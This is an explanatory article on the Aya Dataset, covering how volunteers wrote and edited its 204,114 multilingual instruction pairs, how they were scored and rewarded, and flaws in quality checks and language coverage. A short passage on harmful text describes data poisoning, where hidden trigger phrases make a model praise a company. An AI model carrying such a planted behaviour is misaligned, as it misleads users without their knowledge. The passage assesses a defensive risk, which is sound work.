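# The Aya Dataset: Cohere For AI's human-annotated multilingual instruction data

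## What the Aya Dataset contains and what "human-annotated" means

The Aya Dataset is an open collection of 204,114 prompts and answers in 65 languages, for training language models to follow instructions. Volunteers wrote or edited the pairs during 2023 on a website built for the project. Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs), the research lab of the AI company Cohere, released the dataset in February 2024. "Aya" is the Twi word for "fern". *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the volunteers worked and what they produced. The peer-reviewed version (Singh and colleagues) was published that August.

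A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This alone does not make it answer questions. It may follow a question with another question, because text often does. Instruction fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on prompt–completion pairs. Each pair contains an instruction or question and the answer the model should learn to give. For each pair, the training procedure feeds the model the prompt and adjusts its parameters to make each successive piece of the completion more probable.

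One pair in the Aya Dataset has the Malay prompt "Apakah nasi lemak?" ("What is nasi lemak?"). The completion, three sentences in Malay, describes a traditional Malay dish common in Malaysia, Singapore, Brunei and parts of Indonesia. Cooks prepare the rice with coconut milk to make it rich, and sometimes add pandan leaves for aroma. From thousands of pairs like this, a model learns to answer short Malay questions directly in Malay.

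### Why translated and templated data seemed inadequate

In 2023 most pairs of this kind were in English or came from English. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, a companion paper about a language model, cite an audit in which 73% of popular instruction datasets were primarily English. Singh and colleagues compared their own dataset with earlier ones, as things stood in early 2024:

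| Dataset | Pairs | Languages | English share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 1 | 100% | Generation by a language model |
| P3 | 12 million | 1 | 100% | Templates |
| Flan 2022 | 15 million | 60 | 100% | Templates |
| xP3 | 81 million | 46 | 39% | Templates |
| Okapi | 158,000 | 26 | 45% | Machine translation |
| Bactrian-X | 3.4 million | 52 | 2% | Machine translation and generation |
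| Aya Dataset | 204,114 | 65 | 2% | Human annotation |

The percentages of English don't seem to be measured consistently. Flan 2022 is listed with 60 languages and 100% English, which makes sense only if the percentage refers to the language of the instructions. By that measure xP3 would also be 100% English, since its instructions were all in English, but it is listed at 39%.

Bactrian-X matters more for the argument because its English share is as low as Aya's. It ran English prompts from Alpaca and Dolly (15,000 pairs written by Databricks employees) through Google Translate. The resulting text is in 52 languages but covers the same topics as the English prompts, so it is unlikely to mention nasi lemak. The complaint about translated data was therefore as much about where the text came from as about how much of it was English.

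Translation also introduced errors. Singh and colleagues give the example of the English prompt "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". The translation model NLLB turned the options into the Spanish for "discouraged or tired", so neither was a fish. When professional editors reviewed 200 machine-translated prompts in each of six languages, they changed between 41% (Arabic) and 86.5% (Russian) of them. Many of the changes were small. In French, the editors changed 84.5% of the prompts but only about 6% of the words. These figures describe one translation model from 2022 and don't show how current systems would perform.

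A template is a fixed sentence with a slot, such as "Generate an article for the given headline:", which software fills from an existing dataset, here with one headline after another. Templates can produce millions of pairs with little effort, but the pairs all sound alike. xP3, the closest multilingual predecessor, usually repeated the same template across languages, so a random batch could contain the same example in several languages. A model trained on English instructions also suits users who can write their requests in English. Translating xP3's instructions to match the language of each example had produced slightly better results on non-English instructions. The case for pairs from fluent speakers rested at the time more on variety and cultural content than on any large measured effect.

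The nearest precedent for the Aya Dataset was OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote more than 10,000 dialogues by hand. However, 42.8% of that corpus was English, and covering many languages was not an explicit goal.

### The Dataset and the Collection

Singh and colleagues used translation and templates for a second release, the Aya Collection, which has 513,579,625 pairs in 114 languages. For one part, fluent speakers wrote templates, which the team applied to 44 existing datasets. For another, the team used NLLB to translate 19 datasets into 101 languages. The third part is the Aya Dataset itself, the only one annotated entirely by people.

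The Aya Dataset is part of the Aya Collection and makes up about one in 2,500 of its pairs. The Collection's published statistics exclude the Dataset, but counting it raises the number of languages to 115.

Several accounts confuse the Aya Dataset with the Aya Collection. In *Aya*, a blog note of 13 February, Willison (2024) quoted the figure of 513 million for the training data and inferred that the data were "mostly automatically generated", which is true of the Collection but not of the Dataset. AIMS's *Aya Dataset*, a page of project ideas for students, credits the Dataset with 204,000 human annotations and "millions translated". Labelbox's *Aya Dataset*, a data vendor's page, gets the number of pairs about right but gives the number of languages as 101, which is the figure for the translated data and the Aya model.

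### How much of it people wrote

Contributors could produce a pair in two ways. For an original annotation, they wrote the prompt and the completion themselves. For a re-annotation, they started from an existing pair and edited it. Singh and colleagues break the total down by source:

| Source of the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original annotation | 138,844 | 68.0% |
| Edit of an original annotation | 43,641 | 21.4% |
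| Edit of templated data | 11,013 | 5.4% |
| Edit of machine-translated data | 7,757 | 3.8% |
| Edit of xP3 data | 2,859 | 1.4% |
| Total | 204,114 | 100% |

About 68% of the pairs are new compositions and another 21% are edits of those compositions, so volunteers wrote the original versions of 89% of the pairs. The remaining 21,629 pairs started as older data. The team had loaded about a million machine-translated pairs into the website for editing, but fewer than 1% of them reached the Dataset in edited form.

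A person at least edited every pair, so "human-annotated" is accurate for every row of the table. "Human-written" is accurate for the first row and defensible for the second. Üstün and colleagues overstate the case when they describe all 204,000 pairs as "written by native speakers", because a tenth of the pairs did not begin as native speakers' writing and the project asked contributors only for fluency. English was a second language for 95 of the 130 people who contributed in it.

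The dataset's official description on the sharing site Hugging Face errs in the opposite direction. It defines re-annotations as "human edits of automatically generated prompts and completions", but two thirds of them (43,641 of 65,270) are edits of pairs that volunteers had written.

Even the 68% needs qualifying. The guidelines barred contributors from submitting the output of other language models, but the only check Singh and colleagues describe is review by fellow contributors. One person, with 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, used an extract of text as the prompt and the next stretch of the same text as the completion, instead of composing a question and an answer. That person submitted the pairs but may not have written the extracts.

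The total also overstates the number of separate items. Singh and colleagues released every original annotation, including those later edited, so the dataset may contain both the original and edited versions of a pair. The counts on Cohere For AI's dataset card are consistent with this, as they include all 138,844 originals and all 65,270 re-annotations. Excluding the edits of originals leaves 160,473 pairs.

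The near-copies are hard to find because no field links an edit to its source. Each row has six fields: prompt, completion, language, language code, annotation type and an anonymous contributor number. The type field separates only originals from re-annotations, so a user cannot recover the last four rows of the table from the files. A random split of the data could therefore put one version of a question in the training set and the other in the test set. The official test split was drawn at random from the original annotations and may have the same flaw, since Singh and colleagues mention no step that removes edited versions of those pairs from the training data.

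### The two rules for inclusion

A language needed at least 50 contributions to be included in the Dataset. Singh and colleagues chose this threshold to balance data quality against the small number of volunteers available for some languages. Some languages therefore have very little data, such as Kurdish, the smallest entry, with 79 pairs.

The other rule applied to re-annotations and used edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. If *p* and *c* are the old prompt and completion, and *p′* and *c′* the new ones, the team kept an edit when

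distance(*p*, *p′*) + distance(*c*, *c′*) ≥ 5.

Suppose a prompt asks when Kenya became independent and the completion is "In 1936." One contributor changes the completion to "In late 1936." This adds five characters, including the space, which is enough for the edited pair to enter the Dataset, even though the year is still wrong. Another contributor corrects the year to 1963, but this edit is left out because it substitutes only two characters, for an edit distance of 2. If the unedited pair was an original annotation, it is also in the Dataset, so both versions there give the wrong year.

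The threshold was meant to keep out duplicates of existing data, and it does stop exact and almost exact copies. But it is a poor measure of how much work an editor did. It is also uneven across scripts, because five characters are often less than a word in English but can be a whole phrase in Chinese.

The typical edit probably went well beyond the minimum. Editing lengthened completions by 25% on average, and by 40% when a volunteer had written the original pair, which is consistent with guidelines that encouraged contributors to expand one-word answers. These averages don't show how many edits only just met the minimum.

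### The released files

Cohere For AI's *aya_dataset* repository stores the training pairs in one 137 MB file and the test pairs in another of just under 1 MB. Both files are in Parquet, a compressed format for tables.

A separate table records what contributors reported about themselves: age range, gender, country, languages and dialects. The contributor number links this table to the pairs, so a user can look up, for example, the country and age range of the person behind a particular Hausa answer. Some values are empty, and the ages run from 0 to 121. The table has 1,456 rows, but Singh and colleagues credit the Dataset to 2,007 contributors and count 2,997 registered users. They don't explain how the three figures relate.

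Several totals for the Dataset are in circulation, and most of the differences come from counting different things:

- **204,114** is the published total, and equals the 202,364 training rows and 1,750 test rows in the card's table of splits.
- **204,112** follows from the card's metadata, which has 202,362 training rows. Labelbox has 202,363 in its copy. Gaps of one or two rows make no practical difference.
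- **206,000** appears in the lab's list of releases, Cohere Labs' *Aya Datasets*, next to a description that gives 204,000. The larger number includes the 1,456 rows about contributors, which the viewer on Cohere Labs' *aya_dataset* shows as a separate subset.
- **199,500** is the number Üstün and colleagues used for training, after they had filtered for the languages of their own model and so excluded Wolof.

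The dataset card lists 65 languages, or 71 if six varieties of Arabic and two scripts of Chinese are counted separately. Counting them separately adds six entries, which also explains why Cohere For AI lists 28 high-resource languages (those with plentiful digital text) on the card, while Singh and colleagues list 22 in the paper.

The Aya Dataset's Apache 2.0 licence allows academic and commercial use, whereas the terms of Alpaca and Bactrian-X ruled out commercial use. However, the translated data that volunteers could edit included WikiLingua, a set of article summaries that Singh and colleagues list under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Since the files do not record where a re-annotation came from, a company that wants to avoid pairs derived from WikiLingua has to discard all 65,270 re-annotations and keep only the original annotations.

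## How contributors were recruited, scored and rewarded

Singh and colleagues modelled the project's website, the Aya Annotation Platform, on find-fix-verify, a crowdsourcing method in which different people spot a fault, repair it and check the repair. They collected data through the site for eight months and have published its code.

### From one task to the next

Suppose a Malay speaker submits the question "What is nasi lemak?" with the answer "A rice dish." This is an original annotation. The pair then becomes a re-annotation task for another Malay speaker, who gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down and can edit the question, the answer or both. This second speaker adds that the rice is cooked in coconut milk. In the last task, annotation feedback, a third contributor sees both versions and the editor's name, and rates the edit from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better),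 with 3 meaning no noticeable difference. A reviewer who gives a rating below 5 can also rewrite the pair and explain the rating in a text box.

Older data entered the process at the editing stage. To show newcomers what a pair looked like, Singh and colleagues added machine translations to the site, 100 from each source dataset in each language. A Language Ambassador for Sinhala wrote in *An inspiring open science journey to remember* (2024) of being surprised to find Sinhala prompts already there, but soon realising that they were machine translations and that most made little sense.

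Votes and ratings affected contributors' scores but did not decide what went into the Dataset. A thumbs down did not exclude an original annotation, and an edit only had to meet the edit-distance rule. The released files contain neither votes nor ratings, so users cannot filter by them. Singh and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that every entry was audited.

The written guidelines required text free of spelling and grammar mistakes, a prompt that made the task clear, and a completion that answered the prompt correctly, with both in full, coherent sentences of reasonable length. They also banned text from other language models. As worded, the ban covers only original annotations, and no matching rule barred editors from pasting in a chatbot's answer.

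If an existing pair met the standard, contributors were supposed to give it a thumbs up and move on. They decided for themselves how formal to be, which in Yoruba or French affects the choice of pronoun. When in doubt, they were supposed to imagine the "voice" they would expect a language model to have.

### Recruitment

The project's public call for volunteers, Cohere For AI's *about aya* (2023), invited "everyday citizens, teachers, linguists and lifelong learners" who were fluent in a language other than English. They did not need to know anything about AI, and the call did not mention pay. It appealed to people's ties to their language communities, which would gain access to the next generation of AI tools.

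A total of 2,997 people registered. Singh and colleagues report that they came from 119 countries, while Üstün and colleagues report 110. India had the most registrants, with 346, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each. At first, volunteers could sign in only with an account on Discord, a chat service that is unavailable or little used in some countries. After the team added Google sign-in, registrations jumped in several new countries. About 46% of users reached the site through a mobile browser, so a desktop-only site could have shut out many of them.

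Six volunteer regional leads coordinated the work, two each for Europe and Latin America and one each for Africa and Asia. They selected 84 Language Ambassadors over the course of the project. Some languages had several ambassadors and others had none. Asia and Africa supplied 86% of contributions despite having only one lead each. Singh and colleagues don't know why participation differed so much, but they suggest that the value of people's time, attitudes to sharing data and dissatisfaction with existing technology may all have contributed.

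The Sinhala ambassador's account shows how much could depend on a few organisers. The ambassador saw a recruitment message on Discord in May 2023, filled in a form and agreed in June to represent the language, expecting a weekly meeting and some publicity work. By the end of September the group had decided it was working too slowly. It set targets of 5,000 re-annotations and 4,000 original annotations, recruited more people and passed both targets in the remaining three months. Local groups also helped, and Cohere For AI's *Accelerating multilingual AI through open science* lists nine partner organisations, including a student service club at the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka, a computing faculty in Malaysia and student developer clubs in India.

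Contributors were active on five days on average, usually soon after joining, and only a small fraction stayed for the whole project. The organisers therefore had to keep training newcomers. At a weekly introductory meeting, they demonstrated the site, showed good and bad examples and had everyone submit a few annotations. Many ambassadors also ran weekly or fortnightly sessions where speakers of the same language worked together.

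War and poor infrastructure also reduced participation. Burmese started with 35 motivated volunteers, but they withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar. The Armenian language ambassador left because of a conflict there. Power cuts and unstable internet connections ended some volunteers' video meetings early. The amount of data in a language therefore partly reflects conditions in the country, as well as how many speakers wanted to help.

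### Points and prizes

Contributors earned two points for an original annotation and up to three for a re-annotation, with one each for rating the existing pair, editing the prompt and editing the completion. Singh and colleagues mention no points for annotation feedback, the task of checking the edits.

Leaderboards showed daily, weekly and overall scores, and users could filter them by language. A bot on the project's Discord server posted a daily message that tagged the ten highest scorers, gave totals for each region and counted down the days to the end of data collection. The organisers also held short challenges and sprints. Contributors who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and Aya clothing, with a different package at each level.

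It isn't clear whether these thresholds counted contributions or points. Singh and colleagues write of contributions, but Cohere For AI lists the people who reached each level by "contribution points". If the thresholds counted points, a contributor could have reached the lowest level by writing 250 original annotations, or by voting thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 500 pairs without editing any.

Few people came close to either threshold. Cohere For AI listed 24 people with at least 5,000 points, about 110 more with at least 1,000 and about 35 more with at least 500. Together they make up roughly 6% of registered users.

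### The Aya Score

Points rewarded quantity. Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced the Aya Score, which also took account of what other contributors thought of the work:

Aya Score = max(0, *Q* − 3) × *E* + (*T*₊ / *T*) × *C*

- *E* is the number of re-annotations in which the contributor edited prompts and completions.
- *Q* is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that reviewers gave the contributor in annotation feedback.
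- *C* is the number of original annotations the contributor submitted.
- *T* is the number of those originals that other people voted on during re-annotation.
- *T*₊ is the number of those originals that received a positive vote.

For example, a contributor with 200 edits, an average rating of 4.2 and 100 original annotations, 90% of them approved by voters, would score 330. The edits earn 1.2 × 200 = 240 and the originals earn 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the average rating fell to 3, the edits would earn nothing and the score would be 90.

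The formula has several consequences that Singh and colleagues do not discuss; what follows is an analysis of the published definition. When reviewers have rated every edit, (*Q* − 3) × *E* is the sum of each rating minus 3. An edit rated 5 adds two to the score, an edit rated 4 adds one, and an edit rated 2 takes one away, although the total for edits cannot fall below zero. Similarly, when every original has received a vote, the second half of the formula is simply the number of approved originals. The two systems of reward compare as follows:

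| Action | Maximum points | Maximum added to the Aya Score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an original annotation | 2 | 1 |
| Voting on a pair without editing it | 1 | 0 |
| Voting on a pair and editing both halves | 3 | 2 |
| Rating someone else's edit | None listed | 0 |

Both systems made a well-received edit worth more than a new pair, even though the project mainly aimed to collect new writing from fluent speakers. Neither gave contributors a reason to spend time on annotation feedback, which the Aya Score depended on.

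Quantity could still outweigh quality. A contributor with 1,000 edits and an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 would earn 500 points, while one with 200 edits and an average of 5 would earn 400. Unrated edits also counted in full, at the average of the contributor's rated ones. A contributor with 200 edits would earn 240 points even if reviewers had rated only ten of them, with an average of 4.2.

The ratings also measured improvement over the previous version, so contributors could earn a 5 more easily by repairing a nonsensical translation than by correcting one wrong date in a good answer. This was a reasonable way to get bad data fixed, but it favoured large, visible changes, and contributors gained nothing for correctly leaving a good pair alone.

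The formula can't produce a score when a language has only one contributor. If nobody else votes, *T* is zero and the fraction *T*₊ / *T* is undefined, and without reviewers *Q* has no value either. This could have happened in Zulu and Sindhi, where one person made every contribution. Singh and colleagues don't explain what the software did in such cases. With two or three contributors, the score depends heavily on how generous one or two people are. Reviewers could see whose edit they were rating, and might be competing with that person on the same leaderboard. Nothing in the published design would have prevented them from manipulating the ratings, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

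Singh and colleagues also describe the score in two ways. In the main text they define it as an average of reviewers' ratings, which would not depend on quantity, but in the appendix they give the formula above. The published rankings fit the formula better. Of the 24 people with at least 5,000 points, 21 also appear on Cohere For AI's list of the top "Quality Champions", which is based on the score. The most prolific contributors may also have been among the best, but an overlap this large is what one would expect if quantity raised the score.

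### Before and after the score

After the organisers introduced the Aya Score, people submitted more original annotations and re-annotations, and the completions became markedly longer. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the score, which is plausible because the guidelines asked contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and reviewers who followed them would have rated longer answers more highly.

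However, a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the score caused the changes. The whole project received the score, so there was no comparison group, and other things changed during those months. The Sinhala group, for example, sped up after September because it had set targets and recruited more people, and its ambassador never mentions the score when describing the push. The approaching deadline, the sprints and the arrival of new contributors could also have raised the volume. Completions could have grown longer because the mix of active languages or people changed, even if no individual wrote longer answers. Introducing the score in some languages a few weeks before others would have been a much better test.

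Length is also weak evidence of quality. The formula does not include it, but a reviewer can see that an answer has become longer more easily than they can check a date.

### Unpaid work

Singh and colleagues write that contributors were motivated by community, identity and social justice, not money. For example, the Malagasy ambassador planned to use the data in voice apps for people who cannot read, and the Telugu ambassador included as many poems as possible in Sathakam, a traditional form that chatbots handled badly. More than one contributor worked on the data with their grandparents.

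This account comes from the organisers, who don't report surveying contributors. It is supported by the story of the Sinhala ambassador, who had built apps for typing Sinhala while at school, missed volunteering after university and remembered the project with joy. But someone who stayed to the end and wrote about the project on the eve of the release is not a typical contributor, and people who left after a day might have given different reasons for joining.

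Volunteers in Somalia, Yemen and Palestine received no gifts. None of the carriers the organisers tried would deliver to Somalia or Yemen, and sending a single T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated 294 US dollars.

Cohere did pay the professional editors who corrected machine-translated prompts for a separate test set. They received 30 Canadian dollars an hour, the company's standard rate for highly complex annotation. Their task resembled re-annotation, but they had closer supervision and a second editor checked every prompt. Singh and colleagues don't say how long volunteers spent on a pair. If each pair took five minutes, paying the same rate for all 204,114 would have cost about 510,000 Canadian dollars, not counting review. Üstün and colleagues note that data written by people are far more expensive to collect than other kinds.

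Contributors chose their own hours, had no quota and produced something their communities can use freely, which supports the use of volunteers. The objection is that a company's research lab set the goals and designed the rewards, and that the open licence lets companies profit from the results without paying the people who wrote them.

Researchers have criticised this kind of arrangement in general. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) reports a survey of 81 people who worked on language technology for less-resourced languages. More than two thirds said they had at least once gone without proper credit, such as pay or authorship. Some had been offered company merchandise for months of work, and some had been told that helping speakers of their language was reward enough. The researchers did not name the projects, to protect respondents, so none of these complaints can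 be tied to Aya. They also acknowledge that people with grievances may have been more likely to reply. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of the field, also concludes that developers undervalue the people who produce training data and protect them too little.

Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend paying annotators, ideally under binding contracts, and offering them a way to become authors. Aya did not pay its volunteers, but it made some of them authors. The dataset paper has 33 authors, 14 of whom appear on Cohere For AI's list of Language Ambassadors. Writing a lot of the data was not enough to earn authorship, since only four of the 24 people with at least 5,000 points are among the authors.

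## How good the data are and whose language they record

Singh and colleagues use contributors' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as their main measure of quality. For each data source, they calculate an approval ratio, the share of votes that are thumbs-up. They keep only the 40 sources with at least 20 votes.

The volunteers' original annotations had the highest ratio, about 0.81. Pairs from xP3, the earlier collection built from templates, had the lowest, about 0.50. Machine-translated and other templated data came in between.

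### What approval measures

The voters were other volunteers working in the same language. The ratios therefore show that fluent speakers generally liked what their fellow volunteers had written, but they are weak evidence that the answers were true. A single vote had to cover spelling, clarity, correctness and length, and voters earned a point whichever way they voted. Singh and colleagues describe no step in which anyone looked up facts. A voter who didn't know that Kenya became independent in 1963 could easily approve a fluent, complete sentence giving the date as 1936.

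The guidelines also favoured the volunteers' own pairs by calling for full sentences, since many of the existing pairs had one-word answers. A contributor who followed the guidelines would have voted against a correct one-word answer from xP3. The gap between 0.81 and 0.50 therefore partly measures how well each source matched instructions that only the Aya volunteers had seen.

Some of the ratios may also be imprecise. If ten of 20 voters approve of a source, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and Singh and colleagues don't give the number of votes per source. They also don't break the ratios down by language, so the averages could hide large differences. Every translated source scored above 0.5, yet the Sinhala ambassador found that most of the translations into Sinhala made little sense.

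A ratio of 0.81 means that about one in five votes on the volunteers' own pairs was a thumbs down, and the pairs that received one stayed in the Dataset. If each of the 138,844 original pairs had received one vote, voters would have rejected about 26,000 of them.

*InstructLR* (2025) reports a more informative check on a smaller dataset. A language model drafted its 50,000 pairs in Zarma, a language of Niger. An automated checker flagged suspicious drafts, and five native speakers reviewed them. In the 4,563 highest-priority drafts, the main problems were poor fluency (56%), misused suffixes (24%) and inconsistent tenses (19%). The reviewers' agreement on 351 samples was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Singh and colleagues report neither an agreement score nor a breakdown of errors for any language, so Aya's human-written data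 are less well documented in this respect.

In their paper, Singh and colleagues claim "rigorous quality control across the entire data creation process", but their dataset card describes a quality assessment phase that covered only samples of the data. It doesn't give the sample size or the error rate.

### Longer answers

Editors tended to lengthen completions, and longer pairs generally had higher approval ratios. The correlation between length and approval ratio was 0.27, so length accounts for only about 7% of the variation in approval (0.27 squared). Singh and colleagues don't make clear whether each data point is a single pair or a whole source. If each is one of the 40 sources, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in eleven.

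The Aya Dataset paper argues for longer prompts and complete sentences because longer answers received better votes. But the guidelines had told contributors to add detail and context, and the same contributors then cast the votes, so the correlation could have appeared even if the longer answers were no more useful.

The length of completions relative to prompts varied greatly by language. In Japanese, completions were on average 31% shorter than prompts, while in Urdu they were about 14 times as long and in Yoruba about 26 times. Differences between scripts can't explain this, because each figure compares text within one language. Contributors in different languages probably wrote different kinds of tasks, such as short questions answered with essays or questions about long passages. A model trained on these pairs could learn to write long answers in Yoruba and short ones in Japanese because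 of the volunteers' habits.

### Malformed and mislabelled entries

Despite peer review, one contributor submitted 3,684 pairs in English, Somali and Standard Arabic that contained no instruction, only a piece of text and its continuation. Both parts could be grammatical, but such pairs train a model to continue whatever text it receives, which it already did before instruction fine-tuning. A user who pastes in a Somali news report and expects a summary might get an invented next paragraph.

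Singh and colleagues suggest that the prompts should have begun with "Complete the following partial extract of text:". Another contributor could have added that line, but the faulty original would have stayed in the Dataset beside the corrected version. Singh and colleagues blame the problem on contributors' uneven knowledge of AI, since not all of them understood what a prompt was. The rewards did nothing to discourage it, since 3,684 contributions far exceeded the second reward threshold of 1,000.

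If all these entries were in the release, they would make up 1.8% of the Dataset, but they could be a much larger share of a single language. English has only about 4,200 pairs, and Singh and colleagues list it among the languages least dominated by a few people, so most of the entries were probably in Somali or Arabic. Each row includes its contributor's number, so users who identify this contributor can remove the entries fairly easily. Similar entries from less prolific contributors would be harder to find. Singh and colleagues write of "at least one" such contributor and accept that other pairs without proper instructions probably got through.

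The website also had no tool for changing a pair's language label. If someone submitted a Somali pair under Arabic, a reviewer could edit the text but not move the pair to Somali. Singh and colleagues' file history includes a later change described as "fix language names for train split", but it is unclear from that description whether they moved misfiled pairs or only corrected the names.

The dataset may also include text written by chatbots, despite a ban on it. The sample row on the dataset card contains an English question about festivals in Colombo, Sri Lanka. The answer describes a calendar "adorned with diverse events and festivals" and a "rich tapestry of traditions". This resembles the stock prose of 2023 chatbots, although style alone can't prove its source. Singh and colleagues mention no tool for detecting chatbot text.

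### Harmful text and data poisoning

Contributors had no button for flagging toxic or offensive text and could raise a problem only in a general comment box. Singh and colleagues argue that harmful entries were unlikely to reach the Dataset because contributors reviewed so many of the pairs. They also received no reports of hateful or offensive text during the eight months of collection, though this is less reassuring without a dedicated reporting tool. People also disagree about what is offensive. Singh and colleagues mention a definition of "woke" and political campaign messages as examples that would bother some readers and not others.

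Deliberate sabotage would be harder to notice. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour. They could, for instance, submit a few dozen pairs that praise a certain company whenever an unusual phrase appears in the prompt. Each pair might look harmless to a reviewer who saw it alone. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which very few examples were enough to affect instruction fine-tuning, but note that real attacks have been rare. Open registration made an attempt possible, though they report no sign of one. Peer review offered the least protection in languages with a single contributor, because nobody else could review the work.

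### How many people wrote each language

Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has 14,597 pairs, while Kurdish has 79. If the pairs were divided equally, each language would have about 3,140. Malagasy is a low-resource language, yet it has more than three times as many pairs as English. The amount of data in a language is therefore a poor indicator of how much text already exists in that language online.

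Even a small set can be valuable where little else exists. *BYOL* (2026) counts 688 pairs in Chichewa, a language spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries, and reports finding no large human-curated instruction dataset devoted to Chichewa.

The median language had 15 contributors. The mean was 24.75 because a few languages had far more, including English with 130. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi had one contributor each, although Singh and colleagues name only Sindhi in one passage. Languages with more contributors did not reliably have more pairs.

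Multiplying the mean of 24.75 contributors per language by 65 languages gives a total of about 1,609. The number of individuals must be lower, because this total counts people who wrote in several languages more than once. This fits the 1,456 rows in the table of contributors, and it means that many of the 2,997 registered users wrote nothing that reached the Dataset.

In a language with one contributor, a model learns that person's interests, vocabulary and mistakes along with the language. If the only Zulu contributor habitually misspelt a word, the Dataset might contain no correct spelling of it in Zulu. Testing might not expose the problem, because splitting the Zulu pairs at random puts the same author in both the training and test data. A good result would show only that the model can imitate that author.

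### Region, sex and age

Asian languages account for 58.8% of contributions, African languages for 27.4%, and European, Latin American and all other languages for the remaining 13.8%. This is very different from the original plan, which covered 101 languages: 42 European, 41 Asian, 14 African and four Latin American. Singh and colleagues assigned Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic contributions to regions by the contributor's country.

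Malagasy has about 7% of all pairs, so it probably supplied about a quarter of the African total. The African share can therefore be large even though some African languages, such as Chichewa, have very little data.

About 68.1% of registered users identified as male and 28.5% as female. More than two thirds were between 18 and 35. These figures count every registered user equally, whether they wrote thousands of pairs or none, so they don't show how much of the text came from women or older speakers. Those shares could be calculated from the table of contributors for the people it covers, but Singh and colleagues don't report them.

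### Dialect, formality and mixed speech

A language label often covers several varieties. European and Brazilian Portuguese differ in grammar, spelling and vocabulary, but the Dataset gives both the same label. The Malay data include no contributions in the regional dialects that many people speak in certain Malaysian states. The Dataset does distinguish varieties of Arabic, with separate codes for the standard language and for the Moroccan, Najdi, Ta'izzi-Adeni, Egyptian and South Levantine varieties.

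Only 6.6% of registered users, or about 200 people, reported speaking a dialect. This is recorded in the table of contributors, but the pairs have no dialect field, so someone using the dataset can't tell whether a contributor used their dialect in a particular answer. The contributor behind the Colombo example listed English and Hausa as her languages and Hausa again as her dialect, which doesn't identify a dialect.

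Even a correct language label reveals little about whose culture a text describes. Singh and colleagues warn that the French pairs might contain plenty about the food, songs and history of France but little about Québec, Togo or Senegal, though they give no count. One French pair they print, however, is about *La Sagouine*, a book by Antonine Maillet, who wrote about the French-speaking Acadians of eastern Canada. Other printed examples include an Igbo answer about the new yam festival and a Persian one about a pigeon tower in Meybod, but the Tamil example is a general definition of artificial intelligence. Without a count of local and general topics, readers can't tell how typical the local examples are.

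In many African languages, news is easier to find online than other writing, so Singh and colleagues expect datasets in those languages to lean towards the grammar and vocabulary of news reports. A model trained on these datasets might answer a casual question in the style of a newspaper.

Formality varies in the Aya Dataset because contributors chose it themselves. In Yoruba, the pronoun that roughly means "they" can refer to several people or, respectfully, to one. Japanese, Javanese and German also require choices about how to address or refer to people. The dataset has no field for these choices, so a user can't select only formal or only informal answers, and a model trained on the data may mix the two.

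Gender causes a similar problem. A French answer about "a teacher" should cover both *un enseignant* and *une enseignante* when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Singh and colleagues say that contributors took care over this in new pairs, but editors may have left gendered wording in older data because it was grammatically correct. They also wrongly give Estonian as an example of a language without gender-neutral pronouns. The Estonian pronoun *tema* means both "he" and "she", and Estonian is not in the Dataset.

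The project kept languages separate to make the data easier to classify and use. But many bilingual people mix languages within a conversation or even a sentence (code-switching). Someone who normally combines Hindi and English will therefore find little of their everyday speech in either language's pairs.

The Aya Dataset covers 65 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so about 99% are absent. The dataset card gives this figure as 93%, which seems to come from a misreading of the paper, where 93% is the share of languages that no one uses to train language models.

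### Outside audits

No one appears to have published an independent audit of the Aya Dataset, either as a whole or for any one language. The closest work concerns related datasets.

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, argue that auditors should judge each language in a multilingual dataset separately. They examined 25 Hausa, Swahili and French portions of safety datasets, including the French part of Aya Red-teaming, a separate set of prompts for testing whether models produce harmful content. They did not audit the Aya Dataset, so their findings are not evidence of errors in it.

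One project used the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili but got very different quality. One native speaker per language checked 20 pairs. On the project's quality scale, where 70 was the minimum acceptable score, the Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37. An average across languages would have hidden this difference. The project released the Hausa documents anyway.

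Onuoha and colleagues also found that only six of the 25 portions came with a measure of agreement between annotators for that language. The Aya Dataset has none for any of its 65 languages. Quality did not always rise with a language's resources. Agreement was lowest in Swahili, although they class Hausa as having fewer resources. Users of the Aya Dataset therefore can't safely assume that the high-resource languages are the reliable ones. One weakness of the audit is that a single person assessed each portion, though the team reviewed doubtful cases together.

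Some complaints about "Aya" data concern the machine-translated Aya Collection. In *Translation quality*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user criticised the Collection's translations. A project member agreed that they could be better but said the cost of translation had limited quality control. The criticism does not directly apply to the pairs that volunteers wrote themselves.

An audit of the Aya Dataset could be small. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), a study of text in Lombard, a language of northern Italy and Switzerland, describes an earlier audit of 205 collections of text. The auditors read 100 random samples from each and sorted the errors into categories simple enough for people who did not speak the language to use. In one set of supposed English–Lombard translations, only 12% of the examples were correct and usable.

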